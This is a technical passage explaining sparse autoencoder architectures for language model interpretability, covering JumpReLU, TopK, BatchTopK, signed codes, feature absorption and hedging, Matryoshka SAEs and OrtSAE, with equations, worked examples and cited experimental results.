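Each training step uses a batch of tokens, and hardly any will have a pre-activation exactly at the threshold θ. *Jumping Ahead* therefore uses a kernel, a function that gives weight to values near a chosen point, to select pre-activations within a window of width ε around θ. The training program averages (increase in error − λ)/ε over the batch, counting tokens outside the window as zero. This is a standard statistical estimate of the slope above. The code implements it as a straight-through estimator, which uses the true jump to compute the output and an artificial slope to compute gradients.

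The window's width ε is called the bandwidth. A narrow window contains few tokens, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wide one includes tokens that provide little information about what happens at the threshold. A bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across models and layers once the hidden states had been scaled to an average squared length of 1. The shape of the kernel made little difference.

The same method works for other penalties with jumps. Replacing the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)² trains an SAE to a chosen L0, which avoids searching for the right λ by trial and error. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU with this kind of target and the same bandwidth for its SAEs on Qwen3 models.

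### JumpReLU compared with Gated and TopK

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of Gemma 2 9B, after layers 9, 20 and 31. All the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss less than Gated SAEs did. They performed about as well as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, or slightly better. Human raters found latents from all three designs similarly interpretable. Preliminary experiments on Pythia models gave similar results, but the full comparison covers only Gemma 2 9B.

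JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Even in the least sparse SAEs, these made up under 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than about 80 latents. But 80 latents that each fire on at least 10% of tokens would account for at least eight of the active latents on an average token, which may not be a small share of those active. Gated SAEs, however, had at least as many latents that fired on over 1% of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did.

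JumpReLU's advantage may come partly from the latents that fire very often. *Jumping Ahead* suggests that a loss designed to remove them might push JumpReLU's accuracy back towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, some of the improvement comes from allowing latents that tended to be harder to interpret, and the accuracy curves alone can't show which design is better.

JumpReLU also has an advantage in compute. A Gated SAE runs its decoder twice in every training step, which accounts for the extra 50% in compute. Total training time usually grows by less, because much of it is spent producing or loading hidden states. Once trained, a Gated SAE with shared weights takes about as much compute to run as a ReLU SAE. TopK needs a partial sort of all the pre-activations for every token, though an approximate sort is much faster and gives similar results. JumpReLU needs one pass through the encoder and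 decoder, a comparison for each latent, and no extra loss term to train the thresholds or revive dead latents.

### Signed codes

Latent activations in ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs can't be negative. If a language model represents male and female as opposite ends of one axis, these SAEs need two latents to represent both, with decoder columns pointing in opposite directions. Classical sparse coding allows negative coefficients, so one dictionary entry can represent both ends.

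*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) treats an SAE's encoder as one step of a standard sparse coding algorithm and derives the activation function from the penalty or cap used to enforce sparsity. An L1 penalty leads to ReLU with a subtracted threshold, a penalty on the number of active latents leads to JumpReLU, and a cap on that number leads to TopK. All three derivations also need a separate rule that activations can't be negative. Without that rule, the cap leads to AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations that are largest in absolute value, with their signs. Given pre-activations of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.2 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, and AbsTopK keeps 3 and −2.5.

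Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman" and found an AbsTopK latent that was positive for one word and negative for the other. They report that AbsTopK beat TopK and JumpReLU in reconstruction and interpretability across four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later found that switching from TopK to AbsTopK cut reconstruction error by around 30 to 40% on synthetic data but increased it on both real models tested. The paper suggests that different training procedures may explain the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' results.

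Wieciech and colleagues extended the Gated SAE to allow negative activations. Each latent fires positively when the gate's pre-activation is above a dead zone around zero and negatively when it is below. As in JumpReLU, the thresholds don't reduce the size of the activation. If a fraction p of features come in opposed pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. Their version adds three parameters per latent, so for 2,048-dimensional hidden states it saves parameters once p exceeds about 0.3%.

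They tested this at one middle layer of Pythia-1B and one of SmolLM3-3B, comparing signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to Gated SAEs with 32,768. The table gives the differences at an L0 of 64, averaged over three runs. The last column compares the signed SAEs with Gated SAEs of the same width.

| Model and hidden state | Explained variance, against double width | Dead latents, against double width | Dead latents, against same width |
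|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | +0.016 | −74 points | −48 points |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | −0.008 | −35 points | −26 points |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | −54 points | −2 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | +0.022 | −82 points | −52 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | −0.007 | −62 points | −57 points |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −41 points | +10 points |

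The signed SAE matched a Gated SAE of twice its width, but many of the Gated SAE's latents were dead. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, when both recovered 75% of the loss, 73% of the Gated SAE's latents were dead, against 0.4% of the signed SAE's, leaving about 8,800 working latents in the Gated SAE and 16,300 in the signed one. On the residual stream, the smaller dictionary accounts for the difference in dead latents, since signs did little or nothing to prevent them at equal width. The evidence that signs themselves help is strongest for MLP outputs, where signed SAEs also reconstructed better than Gated SAEs of the same width.

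Signed training can also be unstable. With 32,768 latents on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream, some signed SAEs collapsed, and their reconstructions became far worse than simply outputting the mean activation. Starting with small thresholds and resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented this.

The original argument for signed latents was that one latent could represent two opposed concepts, but the evidence for this is weak. Depending on the model and site, 4% to 77% of signed latents fired often enough in both directions to measure each side. In a blinded check, judges could rarely name an opposition between the two sides. For example, one latent in Pythia-1B fired in one direction on the name "Parent Revolution" and in the other on media owned by Rupert Murdoch. Near-opposite pairs of latents in ordinary Gated SAEs rarely had a nameable opposition either, so such oppositions may be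 less common than the argument assumed.

Signed latents did better in interventions, where increasing or decreasing a latent moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions. Pairs of "opposite" latents in non-negative SAEs did not have this effect. A signed latent can therefore control behaviour in both directions even when its positive and negative activations need separate descriptions.

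## TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders: fixing how many latents are active

In a TopK SAE, the researcher sets the number of active latents directly, so there is no λ to tune. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the idea for images, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in 2024.

### Keeping the k largest pre-activations

The encoder of a TopK SAE is

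z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

where TopK leaves the k largest entries as they are and sets all the others to zero. The loss is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and nothing else. Gao and colleagues left out the encoder bias because it made no difference to the final error, although training took slightly longer without it.

The error on one token is e = x − x̂, and d_i is latent i's decoder column. If latent i is among the k, the slope of the loss with respect to z_i is −2 d_i·e, so gradient descent raises z_i when the error points along d_i and lowers it when the error points the other way. This gradient also reaches the latent's encoder row. Latents outside the top k receive no gradient from that token. The choice of latents has no gradient either, but TopK has no thresholds to train, so it doesn't need JumpReLU's artificial slope.

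The same formula explains why shrinkage disappears. An L1 penalty would add λ to the slope, which would keep z_i below the value that minimizes the error. Without the penalty, the slope reaches zero only when no error is left along d_i, so a feature of size 3 is reconstructed at size 3. Making activations smaller and decoder columns longer also no longer lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues still kept the columns at length 1 because this slightly reduced the error.

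Whether one pass through the encoder picks the right k latents is a separate matter. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which it does, for an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute cosine) between any two dictionary directions, and let the true strengths run from z₁, the largest, down to z_k. Overlap can lower a present feature's pre-activation to z_k − kμz₁ at worst, and can raise an absent feature's to kμz₁ at most. The selection is therefore correct if

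kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁)

The right-hand side is never more than ½. Any 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair that overlap by at least 0.036, so for a dictionary of that size the guarantee can't extend beyond k = 14. Language-model SAEs usually keep more latents than that, which puts them outside the guarantee, though they may still select correctly most of the time.

### The auxiliary loss for dead latents

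TopK removes the L1 penalty that kills latents, but latents can still die because one that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient to move it up the ranking. Training on images of handwritten digits, Makhzani and Frey saw that a few units came to respond to groups of images early on and kept getting stronger, while the rest never changed. To prevent this, they started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

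Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss, called AuxK. The training program flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for about 10 million tokens. For each token, it takes the error e that the live latents left behind, keeps the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations, and has the decoder build an estimate ê of the error from those alone. The full loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

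with α usually 1/32. Because dead latents now rank only against one another, some of them receive a gradient on every token, and it pushes them towards whatever the live dictionary is missing. Once a latent's pre-activation on some token is large enough for the ordinary top k, it is alive again. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version that treats e as fixed, so the extra term changes only the dead latents and leaves the live ones undisturbed. AuxK adds about 10% to the cost of training.

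The other remedy was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Without either remedy, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. *Jumping Ahead* also found few dead latents in TopK SAEs trained with AuxK on Gemma 2 9B.

### Results against ReLU, ProLU and Gated

Gao and colleagues compared TopK, ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs at a width of 32,768. ProLU computes the same function as JumpReLU but trains the thresholds with a different approximate gradient. At a given L0, TopK SAEs reconstructed hidden states better than ReLU and ProLU SAEs and about as well as Gated ones. At an L0 of 128, widening the dictionary reduced the error more for TopK than for ReLU.

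TopK did even better on the language model's loss. On GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019; d = 768), TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents raised the loss less at a given L0 than any of the other designs, including Gated. At an L0 of 128, TopK reconstructions raised the loss less even when the squared error was the same. The comparison with ProLU is limited because one of its two versions never reached an L0 above 25.

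Anthropic repeated part of the comparison and found TopK and Gated SAEs similar to each other and clearly better than L1, even though it had spent less effort tuning them and had not used AuxK. It also counted the latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens. A TopK SAE with k = 20 had 54, and one with k = 50 had 261. A Gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had 8, and an L1-trained SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13.

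Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 depends on width and k. The formula adds a term that shrinks as the dictionary widens to a term that depends only on k. By their coefficients, doubling the width reduces the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The second term is about 20% of the variance at k = 32 and 18% at k = 128, so if the formula holds, even an extremely wide dictionary would not explain much more than 80% of the variance at these settings. They suspect that hidden states contain some components with little or no structure for a dictionary to learn.

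The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 22 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE at the time. When Gao and colleagues put the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of its compute, even though the SAE's loss recovered was 98.2%.

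### The same count for every token

TopK activates exactly k latents for every token, however much or little its hidden state contains. If a token has fewer than k features, the remaining latents fit only noise. If it has more, the SAE has to leave some out. Gao and colleagues raised this problem themselves and said that constraining the average number of active latents would be better.

Their own measurements suggest that the amount does vary. Tokens later in a text were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then. In GPT-2 small, the two most frequent latents, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, both tracked position. One fired more strongly as the text went on, and the other was strongest near the beginning. Gao and colleagues thought that both would have been active on more tokens if the cutoff had not removed their weaker activations.

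A TopK SAE also becomes fitted to the k it was trained with. When Gao and colleagues ran trained SAEs with other values of k, keeping slightly more latents than in training still reduced the reconstruction error, but keeping many more increased it substantially. Adding a second reconstruction loss, computed with 4k latents and given an eighth of the weight, fixed this but made results at k slightly worse.

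Another problem with the cutoff is that whether a latent fires depends on which others outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how often a latent that fires on a text still fires on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the rate for less common latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Changing the SAE's width made little difference. A larger k lowers the cutoff to where many pre-activations are nearly equal, so a small change in wording can reorder them. At layer 8, active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

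Some of those losses may be correct, since a latent that detects a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. The SAEs were also small and trained on only 10 million tokens. Still, a latent can drop out of a TopK code even when its own pre-activation has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues added a training loss that keeps latents active on the original text ranked above their closest rivals on the paraphrase. This raised the rate by 8.8 percentage points on new texts with little effect on reconstruction.

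### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For a batch of n tokens, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the n × k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k active latents per token, but one token may have many more than another. The loss is still the reconstruction error plus AuxK. With a width of 12,288, k = 32 and their batch size of 4,096, the SAE keeps 131,072 of about 50 million pre-activations.

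Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small and one of Gemma 2 2B. On both models, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and raised the language model's loss less. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed better than JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, but it raised the loss less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest level, k = 16. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents.

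The number of active latents did vary across tokens in the BatchTopK SAEs, with some tokens activating a single latent and others more than 80. A cluster of low counts came from the marker that opens each text, which has no text before it. A TopK SAE has to activate k latents even on that marker.

### From a batch rule to a fixed threshold

If the batch rule were used after training, a token's code would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of several batches and average these values to get a threshold θ. After training, the SAE keeps every pre-activation above θ. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains with the exact batch rule and then switches to a threshold.

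A trained BatchTopK SAE therefore computes the JumpReLU function, but all its latents share one threshold θ, while each latent in a JumpReLU SAE has its own. If decoder columns can differ in length, any JumpReLU SAE can be rewritten with a shared threshold by rescaling each latent's encoder and threshold and adjusting its decoder column to compensate. If all columns must have length 1, a shared threshold restricts the SAE because no active latent can contribute a vector shorter than θ.

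The remaining difference between JumpReLU and BatchTopK is in training. JumpReLU fixes λ, the penalty for each additional active latent, and this determines L0, whereas BatchTopK fixes the average L0, which determines the penalty. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK's constraint as giving each token its own penalty and BatchTopK's as giving all tokens in a batch the same one. This shared penalty allows a single threshold to replace the batch rule.

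BatchTopK's direct control of L0 is a smaller advantage over JumpReLU than Bussmann and colleagues suggest. They say JumpReLU needs a lot of tuning to reach a chosen L0, but *Jumping Ahead* also gives a penalty that trains JumpReLU SAEs towards a target L0. BatchTopK does avoid the bandwidth and starting thresholds that JumpReLU needs. After the switch to a threshold, though, its L0 is no longer guaranteed to equal k, and it may drift on text unlike the training text.

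### Which tokens and latents get the places

BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a batch, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls this variation "largely incidental", since several high activations on one token may reflect redundancy or noise. This seems too harsh. If the active directions are at right angles, dropping an activation of size a adds a² to the squared error, so keeping the largest values across the batch gives the lowest error for a fixed total number of active latents. The criticism is stronger when directions overlap, because two latents that point nearly the same way can both have high pre-activations when one would be enough.

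SoftSAE has a small network that predicts how many latents should be active for each hidden state. During training it multiplies the activations by weights between 0 and 1 that add up to this count, so that gradients can reach the prediction, and a penalty keeps the average count near a target. The last phase of training uses ordinary TopK with the predicted counts, because otherwise the SAE can carry information in latents with tiny but nonzero weights. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets the count using a linear probe that estimates how complex the text is.

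Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that rare latents with very strong activations crowd out weaker ones that fire steadily, which they call an "activation lottery". Their method first scores every latent over the batch, for example by the overall size of its activations, and then applies BatchTopK only to the highest-scoring latents.

On Pythia-160M, small pools reduced absorption and did better than BatchTopK when a classifier had to detect a concept from five latents. BatchTopK kept the best combination of reconstruction and automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firing from a written description. The SAEs were trained on only 25 million tokens. Oozeer and colleagues also tested the lottery directly on artificial data. They could not show that BatchTopK misses the weaker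 features, because BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance and their own SAEs trained poorly.

### One example through every activation function

Suppose that an SAE has four latents. Token A has pre-activations (2.0, 0.9, 0.7, −0.5), and token B has (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

| Activation function | Code for token A | Code for token B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 and 4 |
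| ReLU with every bias lowered by 0.75 | 1.25, 0.15, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 1 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.75 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2, both tokens in one batch | 2.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |

Plain ReLU activates more latents on the token with fewer features, because all of that token's small values are positive. Lowering the biases removes these small values but also subtracts 0.75 from every remaining value. JumpReLU selects the same latents but keeps their full values. A Gated SAE whose two paths share directions can also produce the values in the JumpReLU row.

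TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values in total, but TopK drops A's 0.7 and keeps B's 0.3, while BatchTopK does the reverse. If the directions are at right angles and the positive pre-activations are the true strengths, the positive values that TopK drops add 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 to the squared error, and those that BatchTopK drops add 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14.

If token B is instead batched with token C, whose pre-activations are (0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3), the four largest values are 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so B keeps three latents rather than one. The smallest surviving value was 0.7 in the first batch and is 0.2 in this one, and θ is their average, 0.45. With that threshold, A always keeps three latents, B keeps one and C keeps none, exactly as in a JumpReLU SAE with θ = 0.45. The cutoff should vary much less between batches of thousands of tokens.

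### The designs side by side

| Design | What sets sparsity | Does the count vary by token? | What needs tuning | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalty on the sum of activations | Yes | λ | Shrinks activations |
| ReLU with p-annealing | Penalty that moves from L1 towards a count | Yes | λ, the final p and the schedule | Can get stuck in poor solutions if p falls too early |
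| Gated | L1 penalty on the gate's pre-activations | Yes | λ | Up to 50% more computation per training step |
| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of active latents, with learned thresholds | Yes | λ or a target L0, the bandwidth and the starting thresholds | Some latents fire on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret |
| TopK | Fixed k for each token | No | k and, less critically, the AuxK settings | Ignores how much a token contains; latents near the cutoff are unstable |
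| BatchTopK | Average of k over a batch, then one threshold | Yes | k and, less critically, the AuxK settings | Strong activations may crowd out weak but steady ones |

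## How sparsity distorts related concepts, and designs that counter it

All the designs described so far train an SAE to reconstruct hidden states with few active latents. That goal does little harm if features occur independently, but many concepts are related. Every comma is a punctuation mark, for example, and texts about French poetry seldom mention Harry Potter. In such cases, an SAE can often reach a lower loss with latents that don't match the features.

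### Splitting, absorption and hedging

In splitting, one general latent becomes several specific ones as the SAE gets wider. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a wider SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. Split latents can be perfectly interpretable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with an uppercase L. They didn't consider this a serious problem, since a researcher can easily find both. But the wider SAE may no longer have a latent for the general concept, which the language model may well use.

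In absorption, a general latent remains but does not fire on some tokens where it should, because a more specific latent represents its content there instead. For example, a latent might fire on words that start with S, except for "short", which has its own latent. Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent looks right on almost every text a researcher is likely to check.

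Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, so the latent for one mixes in part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this problem and contrasts it with absorption.

| Distortion | What happens to the general latent | What drives it | Which features it affects | Effect of a wider SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
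| Splitting | Several specific latents replace it | Sparsity | A general feature and its special cases | Worse |
| Absorption | It goes silent where certain specific latents fire | Sparsity | A general feature and its special cases | Worse |
| Hedging | It mixes in part of a feature that has no latent | Reconstruction error | Any correlated features | Better |

### Why absorption lowers the loss

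Let p be the direction of a general feature, "starts with S", and c the direction of a specific one, the word "short". Suppose p and c are orthogonal unit vectors and both features are present at size 1 whenever the word appears, so that x = p + c. A single latent with the decoder direction (p + c)/√2 can then replace two, as with the merged features in the section on the L1 penalty. This lowers the L1 norm from 2 to about 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1.

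Merging two features normally causes errors when only one of them occurs, but "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so this merged latent causes no errors. The SAE can keep a separate latent for all the other words that start with S, provided that it doesn't fire on "short". An encoder row of p − c does this, because the pre-activation is 1 on a word with p alone and (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Every reconstruction is still perfect, and the code is sparser than before.

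Chanin and colleagues proved that an SAE can move gradually towards this solution while its loss keeps falling. They gave the general latent the encoder row p − δc and the specific latent the decoder column c + δp, and raised δ from 0 to 1. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout. On "short", the two activations are 1 − δ and 1, so their sum falls from 2 to 1. It falls below 1.41 only because the decoder column grows longer than 1. With Anthropic's length-weighted penalty, the total is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) also derives a lower sparsity penalty under absorption, for features whose sizes keep a fixed ratio.

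Training still favors absorption when the L1 penalty is replaced. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the k places on every token where the specific feature occurs, so another latent can use it to reduce the reconstruction error. In a JumpReLU SAE, absorption lowers the penalty by λ on each of those tokens because one fewer latent is active.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general feature, the first feature's latent absorbed the general feature, while the SAE still recovered the two unrelated features. The effect was weaker when the specific feature could occur alone 5% of the time. The general latent then still fired on inputs with both features, but at 0.67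 instead of 1. A latent may therefore activate weakly on a feature at full strength because another latent carries part of that feature.

### The first-letter experiment

Finding absorption in a real language model requires a feature whose presence is beyond dispute, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states at that final word's token. They looked for the matching latent in SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

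No SAE had latents that classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. The pattern reversed at a high L0.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S, but on "short" it did not fire, and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the "short" latent hurt the model's ability to name the letter far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from its decoder column, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence for absorption because it shows that the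 model was using spelling information inside a latent that appears to be about a word.

The researchers counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the letter's own latents fired, and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1-trained SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK SAEs on Llama. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out tokens where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. Spelling especially favours absorption because a word always implies its first letter, so the rates may not carry over to more loosely related concepts. Still, a latent that seems to detect deception or bias could also fail to fire on some relevant text, and examples of where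 it does fire would not reveal this.

### How hedging lowers the reconstruction error

Now suppose an SAE has only one latent for p and c. In one example in *Feature Hedging*, p occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with c in 10%, and the other inputs are empty. The encoder row and decoder column are the same vector of length 1. If it points exactly along p, the SAE reconstructs p perfectly but always misses c, for an average squared error of 0.1. If it tilts about 17 degrees towards c, the error rises from 0 to 0.08 when p occurs alone but falls from 1 to 0.45 when both occur, which lowers the average to 0.07. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so a latent that is always slightly wrong can have a lower average error than one that represents p exactly.

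When two features occur together less often than chance and only one has its own latent, that latent mixes in a negative component of the other. An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, or hedging between a general feature and its special case, because the mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often in either case. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, a high L1 penalty did prevent hedging when the features had a weak positive correlation.

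To measure hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. The old directions shifted more along the new ones than along random directions. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained at 65,536. In one case, the old latent that shifted most along a new latent for CSS stylesheets in web pages was one for the HTML attribute "rel", which is used to link to stylesheets, among other things.

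Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore brings more hedging.

### What happens when L0 is wrong

Allowing too few active latents can have the same effect as making the SAE too narrow. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five orthogonal features, with two active on average. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each included some of the correlated feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlations were negative, those latents included a negative component of that feature.

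In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 damaged every latent, while at an L0 of 18 many were still correct. Starting at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 recovered the right features, but starting at 2 and raising it did not, because training never fully undid the early mixing. This is another reason to start with a high k, as Makhzani and Frey did to prevent dead latents.

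Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mixing, because an SAE with mixed latents can have a lower error than one with the correct features. With an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that the researchers built from the true features and limited to the same L0. They also proved that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

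This undermines the usual plot of error against L0. Below the true L0, the correct dictionary would rank behind a wrong one. The advantages of Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at low L0 may therefore come partly from more effective mixing.

In a real model nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. When latents mix in parts of the same features, their directions become more alike, so the researchers average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder columns:

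c_dec = average of |cos(d_i, d_j)| over all pairs i ≠ j

The method is to train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the lowest c_dec. On the artificial data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, c_dec rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Since many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, the researchers concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

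That conclusion is less secure than the result on artificial data. On one layer of Gemma, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 around 200 and its minimum was elsewhere in that range, so the figure of 200 depends on using the bend in the curve instead of its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong. In the first-letter experiment, the best latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, so there may be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a BatchTopK SAE seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which is plausible because BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, performed better at high L0.

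### Matryoshka SAEs

If absorption lowers the loss, one remedy is to change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the hidden state without the rest. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. For a list of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M, the loss is

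L = Σ_m ‖x − (b_dec + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m)‖²

plus the AuxK term for dead latents. For an SAE of width 65,536 they used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The SAE computes one code with BatchTopK, and the five reconstructions use successively more of it.

Early latents count in all five loss terms and there are few of them, so general features that help on many tokens tend to take the early places. Suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" is not. If the general latent fires on "short", the smallest reconstruction contains p and misses c, for a squared error of 1. If absorption stops the general latent from firing, the smallest reconstruction misses both, for an error of 2. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss for every reconstruction that includes the general latent and leaves out the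 specific one. This added loss does not arise when both latents are in the same group.

On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also needed only one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK SAEs split the information across three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-words latent that still fired on the name.

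Reconstruction was slightly worse, with explained variance falling from 72% to 70%. At higher L0, the language model's loss was about the same as with BatchTopK. Training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also report better recovery on artificial data and better scores on several SAEBench tests.

Hedging may be the larger drawback. The smallest group has to reconstruct the whole hidden state with 2,048 latents, so it is in effect a very narrow SAE. In the earlier example, when the general latent has to work without the specific one, tilting towards the specific one's direction reduces reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Its evidence comes mainly from narrow SAEs and artificial data, so it is less direct than the measured drop in absorption.

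Chanin and colleagues also noticed that the two distortions pull the general latent's encoder in opposite directions, because hedging adds some of the specific feature and absorption subtracts it. They therefore gave the smaller reconstructions less weight, so that the two effects partly cancel. With each reconstruction weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one, SAEs on Gemma 2 2B did better on several tests than ordinary SAEs or standard Matryoshka SAEs. However, one set of weights can't balance every pair of features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested losses don't guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

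### OrtSAE

In the example, the true features have a cosine similarity of 0, but an absorbing latent with the direction (p + c)/√2 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general latent's direction p. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises this similarity directly. At each training step, it divides the latents into random groups of 8,192, finds each latent's highest cosine similarity with another in its group, and adds the mean square of these values to a BatchTopK SAE's loss. Using groups avoids comparing all pairs, which would take too much computation in a wide SAE. With 65,536 latents, a given pair shares a group about once every eight steps.

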